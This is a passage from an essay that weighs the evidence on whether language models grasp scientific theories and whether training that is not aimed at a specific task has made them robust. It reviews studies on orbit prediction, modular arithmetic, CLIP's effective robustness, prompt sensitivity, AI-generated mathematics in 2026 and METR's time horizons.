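3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c). Three o'clock is at 90°, so it scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Two and four o'clock score 0.87, and nine o'clock scores −1.

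Three o'clock wins. The method never has to subtract 12 from 15, because a full turn leads back to the same angle.

The scores of neighbouring answers are rather close, and with 113 numbers they would be almost equal, since one step is only about 3°. The network separates them by adding up scores from five different step sizes. On the clock, we could add a second set of scores based on steps of 150°. Two and four o'clock then get −0.87, which cancels their earlier 0.87, while three o'clock gets another 1. Three o'clock now has a total of 2, and the next highest total is 1.

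The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Without the five rotations, the network did no better than chance, but it did slightly better than before when they removed everything at other step sizes. They also found that the rule had formed gradually. The sudden improvement on new sums came later, while training was removing the memorized answers that were still interfering. This removal depended on a penalty for large parameters, and the late improvement didn't happen without it.

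This is a counterexample to the idea behind the second premise. The network could get every training sum right by memorizing, and at first it did, but further training replaced the memorized answers with a rule. The network uses this rule but can't state it. The rule has few of the other features of a theory. It doesn't explain anything, and the network can't apply it even to a clock with 114 numbers, because it has no way to represent the extra number. The network also saw almost a third of all possible cases during training, while scientists infer a theory from a tiny fraction of the cases it covers.

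Networks can also learn different methods for the same sums. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites research by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn one of two methods for modular addition. One resembles the way people read a clock, and the other, which the researchers named "Pizza", is unfamiliar but interpretable. Quirke and Barez found that transformers trained to add longer numbers handle the digits in parallel, using different methods for different positions.

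### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn what Newton discovered. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

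We can't tell from this accuracy alone whether the network uses Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law or a collection of shortcuts. To find out, the researchers developed an "inductive-bias probe", which tests how the network extends new examples. Despite the name, it doesn't read the model's activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in some ways and not in others. Someone who thinks about orbits in Newton's terms will extend new examples in ways that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

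The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler test from the same study, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. A model first learns to predict the walker's next move from sequences of moves. If the walker starts at position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2.

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
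3. Have the model predict the labels of other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

A model that keeps track of the position should always give the two sequences above the same label, even though they look different. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. The transformer's predicted moves were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating sequences that end in the same position alike. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

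For the orbits, the researchers created 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on each task, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. So it wasn't generalizing from the examples in line with Newton's theory.

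They also trained the network further to predict the gravitational force itself. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they had a program search for formulas that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's law. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

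I doubt that the network calculates cosines of cosines of masses, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even if the predictions are almost all error. The better evidence is that no single formula fitted all five samples, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb.

The further training could have damaged some of what the network had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this worry in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". If the training did cause such damage, the network might embody more of Newton's theory than the probe suggests. It would still lack one mark of theoretical knowledge, because whatever it had learned about physics didn't transfer to the new tasks.

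A model that does poorly on the probe may also have learned something useful. A transformer trained on Othello moves did no better on the probe than an untrained one. But after both were trained further to judge which colour had more discs, the one that had learned from Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

### A test of general language models

The orbit network learned only from coordinates, while a general language model is also trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025. For each of five solar systems, a model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, and had to supply the strength at the rest. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers measured gravitational force.

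Someone who recognized the force could have calculated the answers. In the researchers' sample prompt, the sun is at (0, 0), and at one moment the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the number is 0.00002908. The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law, this product is the same at every position, and another position in the prompt also gives 0.0212. At the last moment the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 656.5, so the missing number must be 0.0212 / 656.5 ≈ 0.0000323.

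Most of the models' predictions were poor. This supports the sceptic's fourth premise, at least for 2025, since the models were trained on many explanations of Newton's law and still failed to apply it when they weren't told it was relevant. But the prompt also asked for all 450 numbers in a single answer, which takes a lot of arithmetic, so a model might have recognized the law and then made mistakes or taken shortcuts. Asking for three numbers, or letting the models write a short program, would have shown whether the problem was recognizing the law or doing the arithmetic.

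### Changing the set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers had set it up. They used a simpler problem, with one planet and a fixed sun, and made three changes.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn how the positions were arranged. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's map was still blurred, with a circular orbit appearing as a fuzzy cloud of points. Since gravity depends on distance, a network with a poor map has little chance of calculating it. They therefore gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

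This caused small errors to build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own errors.

The last change limited how far back the network could look. In Newton's theory, the two latest positions are enough to predict the next one:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

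For example, suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where GM is 1, and a time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). The acceleration towards the sun is 1, which moves the planet by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to (0.98, 0.20), back on the circle.

Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to search the network's activations for information about the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse. In this table, 1 means the probe could read the information perfectly.

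| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to have calculated forces, as Newton would, when it had two positions, but with 100 it seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler would. So transformers can learn something like Newton's law from orbits alone, and the original failure was not a limit of the design.

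The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because an ellipse based on many points is less sensitive to noise. This makes a different form of the sceptic's second premise more plausible, namely that training on prediction favours whatever predicts best, which isn't always the theory that explains most. The network calculated forces only when the researchers took away the information it needed for the easier method.

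Liu and colleagues knew which information to take away because they already knew Newton's theory. Their simulated planets all orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn how the sun's mass affects it. The evidence also comes only from probes. Changing the force state and checking whether the planet turns more sharply would directly test whether the network embodies the law. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a network of this kind would handle situations unlike its training. They acknowledge that it doesn't output Newton's equations, and that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for.

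### Which claims a model gives up

Astronomers in the nineteenth century found that Uranus wasn't quite where Newton's law predicted. They could have given up the law. Instead, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Their reasoning depended on the fact that a law makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that

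the law is false, or another assumption is false, or the observation is mistaken.

Quine, the philosopher who raised the objection about rules of grammar, described our beliefs as a web. Logic, mathematics and general scientific claims are near the centre, where many other beliefs depend on them, and particular observations are at the edge. Any belief can change, but people prefer to change those near the edge. This view, a form of holism, suggests that someone who grasps a theory should also have a sense of which claims to protect when something unexpected happens.

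In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested whether language models protect general claims in this way. They paired each of 1,709 scientific facts with an invented observation that contradicts it, such as a kidney that isn't in the abdomen. In the first task, the model chose whether the observation was best explained by the fact being false or by something else, such as a mistake. In the second, it chose whether to revise the fact or the assumption that there was no such mistake. In the third, it wrote its own conclusion. The table shows how often some of the models avoided simply rejecting the fact.

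| Model | Choosing an explanation | Choosing what to revise | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 62.1% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |

The first two tasks present the same choice in different words, because revising the assumption that nobody made a mistake means accepting that somebody did. A model with consistent priorities should therefore get the same score on both. GPT-4's scores differ by 63.9 percentage points, so it must have contradicted itself on at least 63.9% of the facts. In the kidney example, it chose to revise the anatomical claim.

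Kim and Thorne also gave each of ten people 100 questions from one of these two tasks. Of the five who chose what to revise, three protected the fact more than half of the time, and the other two did so more often than the GPT models. The comparison is rough because so few people took part.

Keeping the fact isn't always right, either. One fact was "sharks live in oceans", and the contrary observation was a shark in a freshwater lake. Bull sharks do swim into lakes, so it would be reasonable to change "sharks" to "most sharks", and nothing important depends on the original claim. Kim and Thorne warn against concluding that the models have a mistaken epistemology, since holism is only one theory among many. But this doesn't excuse the contradictions, which suggest that which claim these older models gave up depended largely on the wording of the question, not on the claim's importance.

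### New mathematics in 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of deriving, because a model can't repeat a proof that nobody has found. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its tests on such problems after its models reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

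Some of these proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The others depend on human checking, which takes much longer. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

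Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That list would show how reliably the model can derive new results. Even without it, a correct proof of a previously unproved result is evidence that the model can sometimes derive new results.

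In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, as a paper and a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean check may have confirmed the result but not the paper's argument.

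It is also unclear how much of that solution was new. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence of derivation, though completing a proof from someone else's ideas can still require a lot of it.

Three more results followed on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic problem. Hundreds of papers assume it is true. If the disproof is correct, it will be especially hard to explain as repetition, because the training text would have favoured the opposite conclusion. OpenAI has published a Lean proof, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts examining it. But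 SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that these experts have stressed that their participation doesn't certify the result. Another claim, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, rests on a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI had not released when Hindustan Times reported on it.

We can learn little about embodying from these results. A proof doesn't record the internal states that produced it, and outside researchers can't run interventions on an unreleased model. The model could have a compact grasp of number theory, or it could combine thousands of memorized techniques and discard the attempts that fail. Either would count as deriving if the proofs are correct.

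It is also unclear how well the manuscripts explain why their results are true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. A proof can establish that a claim is true without showing readers why. But even a brilliant mathematician can be bad at explaining the subject to others, so bad writing doesn't show that the model lacks a grasp of it.

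The sceptic's fourth premise, that models always fail on questions unlike their training text, is false if even a few of the new results are correct and the model didn't take them from anyone else. The conclusion that models only repeat theories then no longer follows. A sceptic could still say that mathematics is a special case, because a mathematical problem usually states everything the solver needs. In the test with the planet's coordinates, the hard part was noticing that Newton's law applied. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also chose some of its own problems, which would take similar judgement, but Infobae reports that the company didn't answer a question about this. A doctor with an unusual patient first has to recognize which principles are relevant, and a correct proof is not much evidence that a model could help her with that.

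## Has training without a specific task made models robust?

An unusual patient is a hard case for a model because she differs from the patients in its training text. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up despite such differences and despite changes that shouldn't matter, such as a typo in the question. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training or tests.

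Many researchers expected language models to cope well with distribution shift because these models learn from all kinds of text rather than from examples of one task.

### Why general training was supposed to help

In the 2010s, researchers usually trained a separate model for each language task. To build one that answered questions about a text, they collected thousands of passages with questions and correct answers, trained the model on most of them and tested it on the rest. Since the training and test questions came from the same collection, a model could score well by relying on patterns that held only in that collection. For example, if the answer was nearly always in the first sentence of the passage, the model could learn to choose an answer from that sentence without using the question.

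In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues called the machine learning systems of the time "brittle" and "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They suspected that training on a single task, with data from a single domain, was a major cause, and thought that robust systems would probably need training on a wide range of tasks and domains.

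One could try to provide this by combining many collections of examples, but the two most ambitious attempts so far had combined only 10 and 17. For a system that is supposed to learn how to do tasks in general, each collection is only one example, and models typically need hundreds or thousands of examples. Radford and colleagues therefore turned to the tasks that already appear in ordinary web pages. A specialist system learns

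P(output | input)

while a general one has to learn

P(output | input, task)

The right output for "chat" is "cat" if the task is to translate from French, and something like "an informal conversation" if the task is to define an English word. Since people can describe a task in words, the description can be part of the text the model reads.

Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token in the text of about 8 million web pages. On a test of questions about documents, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four earlier systems without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples. A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the much larger GPT-3 was far better at "task-agnostic, few-shot" performance, where the prompt contains a few examples of the task and the parameters stay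 the same. These results showed that general training can teach a model many tasks, but not whether the model does those tasks equally well when the inputs change.

Separate tasks then largely disappeared from the field. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (Litschko and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used to define a task, choose which features of the input a model would use, collect a dataset and agree on how to score the results. With ChatGPT and similar models, users describe tasks in their own words, including tasks that no researcher has defined. Litschko and colleagues think this makes it harder to know when to trust a model. A good benchmark score is a reason to trust a model on the task that the benchmark covers, but people constantly use models for other tasks. It is also often unclear whether the training text included the test questions.

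Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, also worry about using one general method everywhere. Physicists have reason to expect a few laws to cover many phenomena, because all matter consists of the same particles, but there is no comparable reason to expect one network design to suit every problem. If many products depend on the same few models, they may also share the same weaknesses.

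### The argument that the promise failed

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, dispute the claim that language models are robust, which they trace partly to Radford and colleagues. Their criticism is the core of a longer argument whose parts come from different people.

1. Systems trained on a single task are brittle.
2. Training one model on broad data, without a specific task, should make it robust.
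3. Language models have had this training.
4. Language models are still brittle.
5. So training without a specific task has not made models robust.
6. A system that knows something can still use it when the wording or the circumstances change.
7. So language models lack knowledge.

Radford and colleagues hold the first premise and hoped for something like the second. Brown and colleagues' description of GPT-3 suggests the third. Rogers and Luccioni defend the fourth. Fodor (2025) also defends it in *Line Goes Up?* and thinks that brittleness shows a lack of real understanding. The sixth resembles Nozick's requirement that a belief survive slightly different circumstances.

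"Brittle" can describe very different degrees of failure. In 1987, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the AI programs of their time had a plateau of competence with "steep descents into complete incompetence" at its edges. For example, a program with rules for diagnosing blood infections could not help with a broken leg. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models no longer fail completely on unfamiliar inputs, but object that small changes to an input can still lead to very different outputs. To find out whether general training has helped, we need to compare how much different models' outputs change when their inputs change slightly.

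### Effective robustness

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. ImageNetV2 is a later collection that other researchers built in nearly the same way. People do about equally well on both, but a typical classifier that labels 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly gets about 63% right on ImageNetV2.

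It would be misleading to compare models only by their scores on the new photographs, because a classifier that improves on ImageNet usually improves on ImageNetV2 as well. Researchers therefore use a measure called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score would have:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models that predicts acc₂ from acc₁.

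CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did better than this curve. It learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and can classify a photograph by finding the label that fits it best. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP loses only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while ordinary models lose 12. These losses give the following comparison for models that score 75% on ImageNet.

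| Model | ImageNetV2 | Expected from ordinary models | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63% | 63% | 0 points |
| CLIP | 69% | 63% | 6 points |
| A model that loses nothing | 75% | 63% | 12 points |

A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than an ordinary classifier. If ordinary classifiers that get 60% on ImageNet get 47% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 60% and 58% has an effective robustness of 11 points. An ordinary classifier that gets 63% on ImageNetV2 still makes fewer mistakes on those new photographs, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants correct labels.

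*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the model narrowed the gap between accuracy on standard test data and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. It also gives a reason to expect this. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in that dataset, such as a typical background for a certain animal. CLIP hadn't trained on ImageNet, so it had no opportunity to learn these patterns.

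### Varied data or general training

CLIP was trained on more images, and more varied ones, than ordinary classifiers. It also used text in place of fixed labels and a different training method. Fang and colleagues ran experiments to separate the effects of these differences on robustness.

To test the effect of text, the researchers needed images with both labels and captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from the website Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one model on these photographs and captions, using CLIP's training method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Training on captions did not improve effective robustness.

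They then did roughly the reverse, using a varied collection of about 15 million web images. They first trained a network on the images alone, then labeled images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names and trained the network further on those labels. This classifier matched the performance of CLIP training without using a language model. The number of images doesn't explain the gains either, since earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

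Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of CLIP's training images explains almost all of its robustness. Text helped indirectly, because nobody has to sort captioned images into fixed classes before training, so varied images are easier to collect. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also finds that CLIP models trained on varied web data are robust and those trained only on the ImageNet captions are not. It reports that further training on ImageNet makes a robust CLIP model less robust, though still more robust than an ordinary classifier.

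In 2019, Radford and colleagues blamed models' lack of robustness on the combination of single-task and single-domain training. For image models, the evidence supports the part about domains. Training on an ordinary classification task made them just as robust as training on matching images to captions, as long as the images were varied.

This makes CLIP's success less impressive in one respect. If its training images included plenty of sketches, then a test on sketches is a shift for a classifier trained on photographs but not much of one for CLIP, and doing well on it doesn't show that CLIP would adapt to kinds of images it hasn't seen. Gal (2021), in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, had already warned that the robustness of such models is closely tied to how people selected their training data, which could harm a user whose application needs something else. *Benchmarking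 Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was largely confined to natural shifts, which come from ordinary variation in, for example, lighting and location. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP generally did no better than standard models.

### Predicting the next word is also a task

The third premise is that language models have been trained without a specific task. Taken literally, this is false, because predicting the next word is a task, and it affects how models perform on other tasks.

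In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding is mechanical, so the probability of the hidden sentence shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. A model trained to predict text learns to favour probable words. This usually helps, and may even help when a message contains a copying error, but here it competes with the rule the model is supposed to follow.

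In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable. Reinforcement learning had weakened the effect of next-word prediction but not removed it. o1 is now an old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

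"Task-agnostic" is also misleading about the training data. Radford and colleagues found sentences in GPT-2's training text that give a French phrase with its English translation, so GPT-2 had examples of translation even though nobody had collected them for that purpose. Rogers and Luccioni point out that developers who notice a weakness often collect or create more data for that problem. Later training deliberately adds more tasks.

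A current model has trained on one very general task and many particular ones, which makes it weaker evidence about training without tasks. If the model is brittle, that doesn't show that training without tasks fails, since nobody has tried it, and if it is robust, the particular tasks may be part of the reason.

### Truth that depends on the wording

When a model answers one version of a question correctly and another wrongly, it may have the relevant information but fail to use it, or the information may be available only for some wordings. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining the internals of ten open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

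They started with true and false statements from four benchmarks. For two of their three methods, they trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations at the last token. For the third, they asked the model whether each statement was true and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. Then they changed the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, so that "Berlin is the capital of Germany" might become "The capital of Germany, Berlin is".

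To measure how unusual a statement was for a model, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 1/50, the perplexity is 50. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely followed how rare the statement's word sequences were in that text.

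In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all three methods separated true from false almost perfectly on simple statements in their original form, scoring at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell as the statements became more unusual. The researchers had retrained the probes on the changed statements, so the decline wasn't simply because the probes had learned from normal sentences. For questions that the model had answered correctly in a standard test, truth was easier to read from the activations, but the scores fell at least as steeply.

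Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training text, but several of their own results complicate this. Negating statements didn't harm the performance of the most flexible probe, which suggests that earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences because of flaws in the probes, not in the models' representations. Translation did more harm than perplexity would predict, since the translated statements had no higher perplexity than the originals. Having more text about a subject also didn't make knowledge of it more robust. Knowledge of some familiar subjects, such as American history, was fragile, while knowledge of electrical engineering, a less familiar subject, held up better.

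The tests also didn't measure how often people would still recognize the altered statements as true, and enough typos will make any sentence unreadable. A probe that reads one token's activations can miss information that the model would recover if it first wrote out a corrected version of the sentence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least robust according to the flexible probe, but when the researchers asked models directly, larger ones were slightly more robust. The study is good evidence that these models don't mark every true statement as true regardless of its form, but weaker evidence that they lose the fact whenever the form changes.

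### Changing the questions

Most evidence for the fourth premise comes from changing questions and comparing the answers. Fodor collects examples from older models. When various questions were slightly reworded, ChatGPT changed its answers 20% to 40% of the time. GPT-4 got almost everything right on some versions of a test about false beliefs, but everything wrong on two of the five. In multiple-choice tests, changing the order of the options changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Fodor argues that people make mistakes in such tasks because of lapses of attention or limited memory, while language models make them because they rely on superficial rules of thumb.

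Newer tests give a more mixed result. *FLUKE* (2025) makes the same set of linguistic changes to the inputs of many tasks and records which changes affect the answers. General language models were more robust on average than earlier pretrained models, though some were still very sensitive to particular changes. How much a change mattered depended on the task. For example, negation is known to be difficult for language models, but it had almost no effect on finding names in a text, since "Anna did not visit Paris" contains the same names as "Anna visited Paris".

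Models that reason before answering were more robust than other language models on school mathematics, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and working out what a pronoun refers to. They were less robust at finding names and detecting contradictions in a dialogue, so reasoning does not make models more robust on every task. The comparison with earlier models can't isolate the effect of general training, because the newer models were also larger and trained on much more data.

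Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, think researchers have overestimated the problem by testing models on tasks that are difficult for them. Across several models and datasets, they found a strong correlation between how well models do a task and how consistently they answer when the question is reworded. They conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task, and that measuring it separately may deserve less emphasis.

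Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If a model is right 98% of the time on each of two wordings, its answers can differ on at most 2% + 2% = 4% of the questions. If it is right 60% of the time on each, they can differ on up to 80%. Near-perfect accuracy on every wording therefore guarantees high consistency. But near-perfect accuracy on one wording doesn't guarantee the same on another, so someone who relies on a published benchmark score needs to know whether it carries over to other wordings.

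Even so, the finding is good news for users. If a model has reached 98% on a varied set of questions about capital cities, an odd choice of words is unlikely to make it name the wrong capital. The finding also makes it unlikely that brittleness is a fixed property of language models, since the same model can be robust on one task and brittle on another.

### Situations nobody planned for

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) is about changes that nobody has thought of, which tests with typos or reworded questions don't cover. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be expressed as a probability, from uncertainty, which can't. A roulette player faces risk, but nobody could have given the probability that wheels would be invented, because describing that possibility would already have required the idea.

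Lehman and colleagues define robustness to such uncertainty as the capacity to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that machine learning neglects it. Its standard theory assumes that a system will work in the same environment in which it trained, and many researchers simply hope that larger models will handle other environments. They give the example of American drivers, who regularly rent cars in Britain and manage to drive on the left. It would be very ambitious to expect this of a self-driving system trained only on American roads.

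Lehman and colleagues contrast this with evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in waters unlike those their ancestors had lived in. They attribute the mussels' success to evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms while new circumstances keep eliminating those that can't cope. AI developers instead try to anticipate problems, train one system on them and release it.

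The comparison flatters evolution somewhat. Many organisms that people carry to new places die there, and we hear mostly about the successful ones. American drivers also know before they land that the British drive on the left, so this particular change isn't unforeseen. But the underlying criticism applies to the theoretical case for general training as well. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks t drawn from some distribution Q:

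E_G(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

They argue that learning n tasks together reduces a standard bound on the error in estimating future performance by a factor of about √n, so with 100 tasks the bound is a tenth as large. This helps explain why training on many tasks is useful. However, the result applies to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, and an unforeseen situation may fall outside that distribution.

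ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to testing models on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model at the release was about 0.5%, which looked like strong support for the fourth premise.

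In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its moves and controls what stays in its input. The first was the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The second had features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's input over a long session.

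Since the model was the same, the difference of 37 points can't be due to its parameters alone. It seems to be partly due to contextual memory. A player who forgets what a button did an hour ago has to press it again, however clever she is. If so, the score of 62.7% understates the model's competence. But a person doesn't need a special notebook for each new game, and a user who connects Astra to her own software may get something closer to the lower score. Performance in use depends on the whole system, which is more capable with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one.

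Either score is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot handle new problems, but neither shows that they can handle every kind of new problem. Developers had six months to prepare for this style of puzzle, even if they hadn't seen the hidden environments, whereas nobody will announce the format of a real emergency in advance. Fodor cautions more generally that a test becomes a worse measure of ability once people design systems to do well on it.

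### Reliability and robustness

Reliability is how often a system succeeds under given conditions, and robustness is how little its success depends on those conditions. If model A answers 90% of questions correctly in plain English and 88% in Yoda's word order, while model B answers 99% and 60%, then B is more reliable in plain English but A is more robust. A model that answered half the questions correctly under every condition would be perfectly robust but of little use.

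Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that reliability is not enough for confidence in a model, because a model with a high proportion of correct outputs may still rely on the wrong features. For example, a program might recognize pneumonia in X-rays by a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on them. It could be right nearly every time at that hospital but useless at another where the machine doesn't leave the mark.

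The research organization METR measures how reliably models complete long tasks, mostly in programming. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% time horizon) or 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

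A success rate of 50% is too low for most work. To see what higher standards cost, suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With h = 320 minutes, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 103 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than 5 minutes. This is a simplification, and the 80% horizons that METR estimates from its tests can be shorter. But the UK AI Security Institute calculated in 2026 that 80% horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so reliability is improving quickly too.

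These figures don't measure robustness, because they come from one collection of tasks under one set of conditions. A model with a longer horizon could also be more sensitive to how its instructions are worded. In practice, though, horizon and robustness are connected, because a long task puts a model in situations that its instructions didn't mention, such as a missing file or an unexpected error. A model that couldn't cope with any of them would rarely finish.

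### Whether brittleness shows a lack of knowledge

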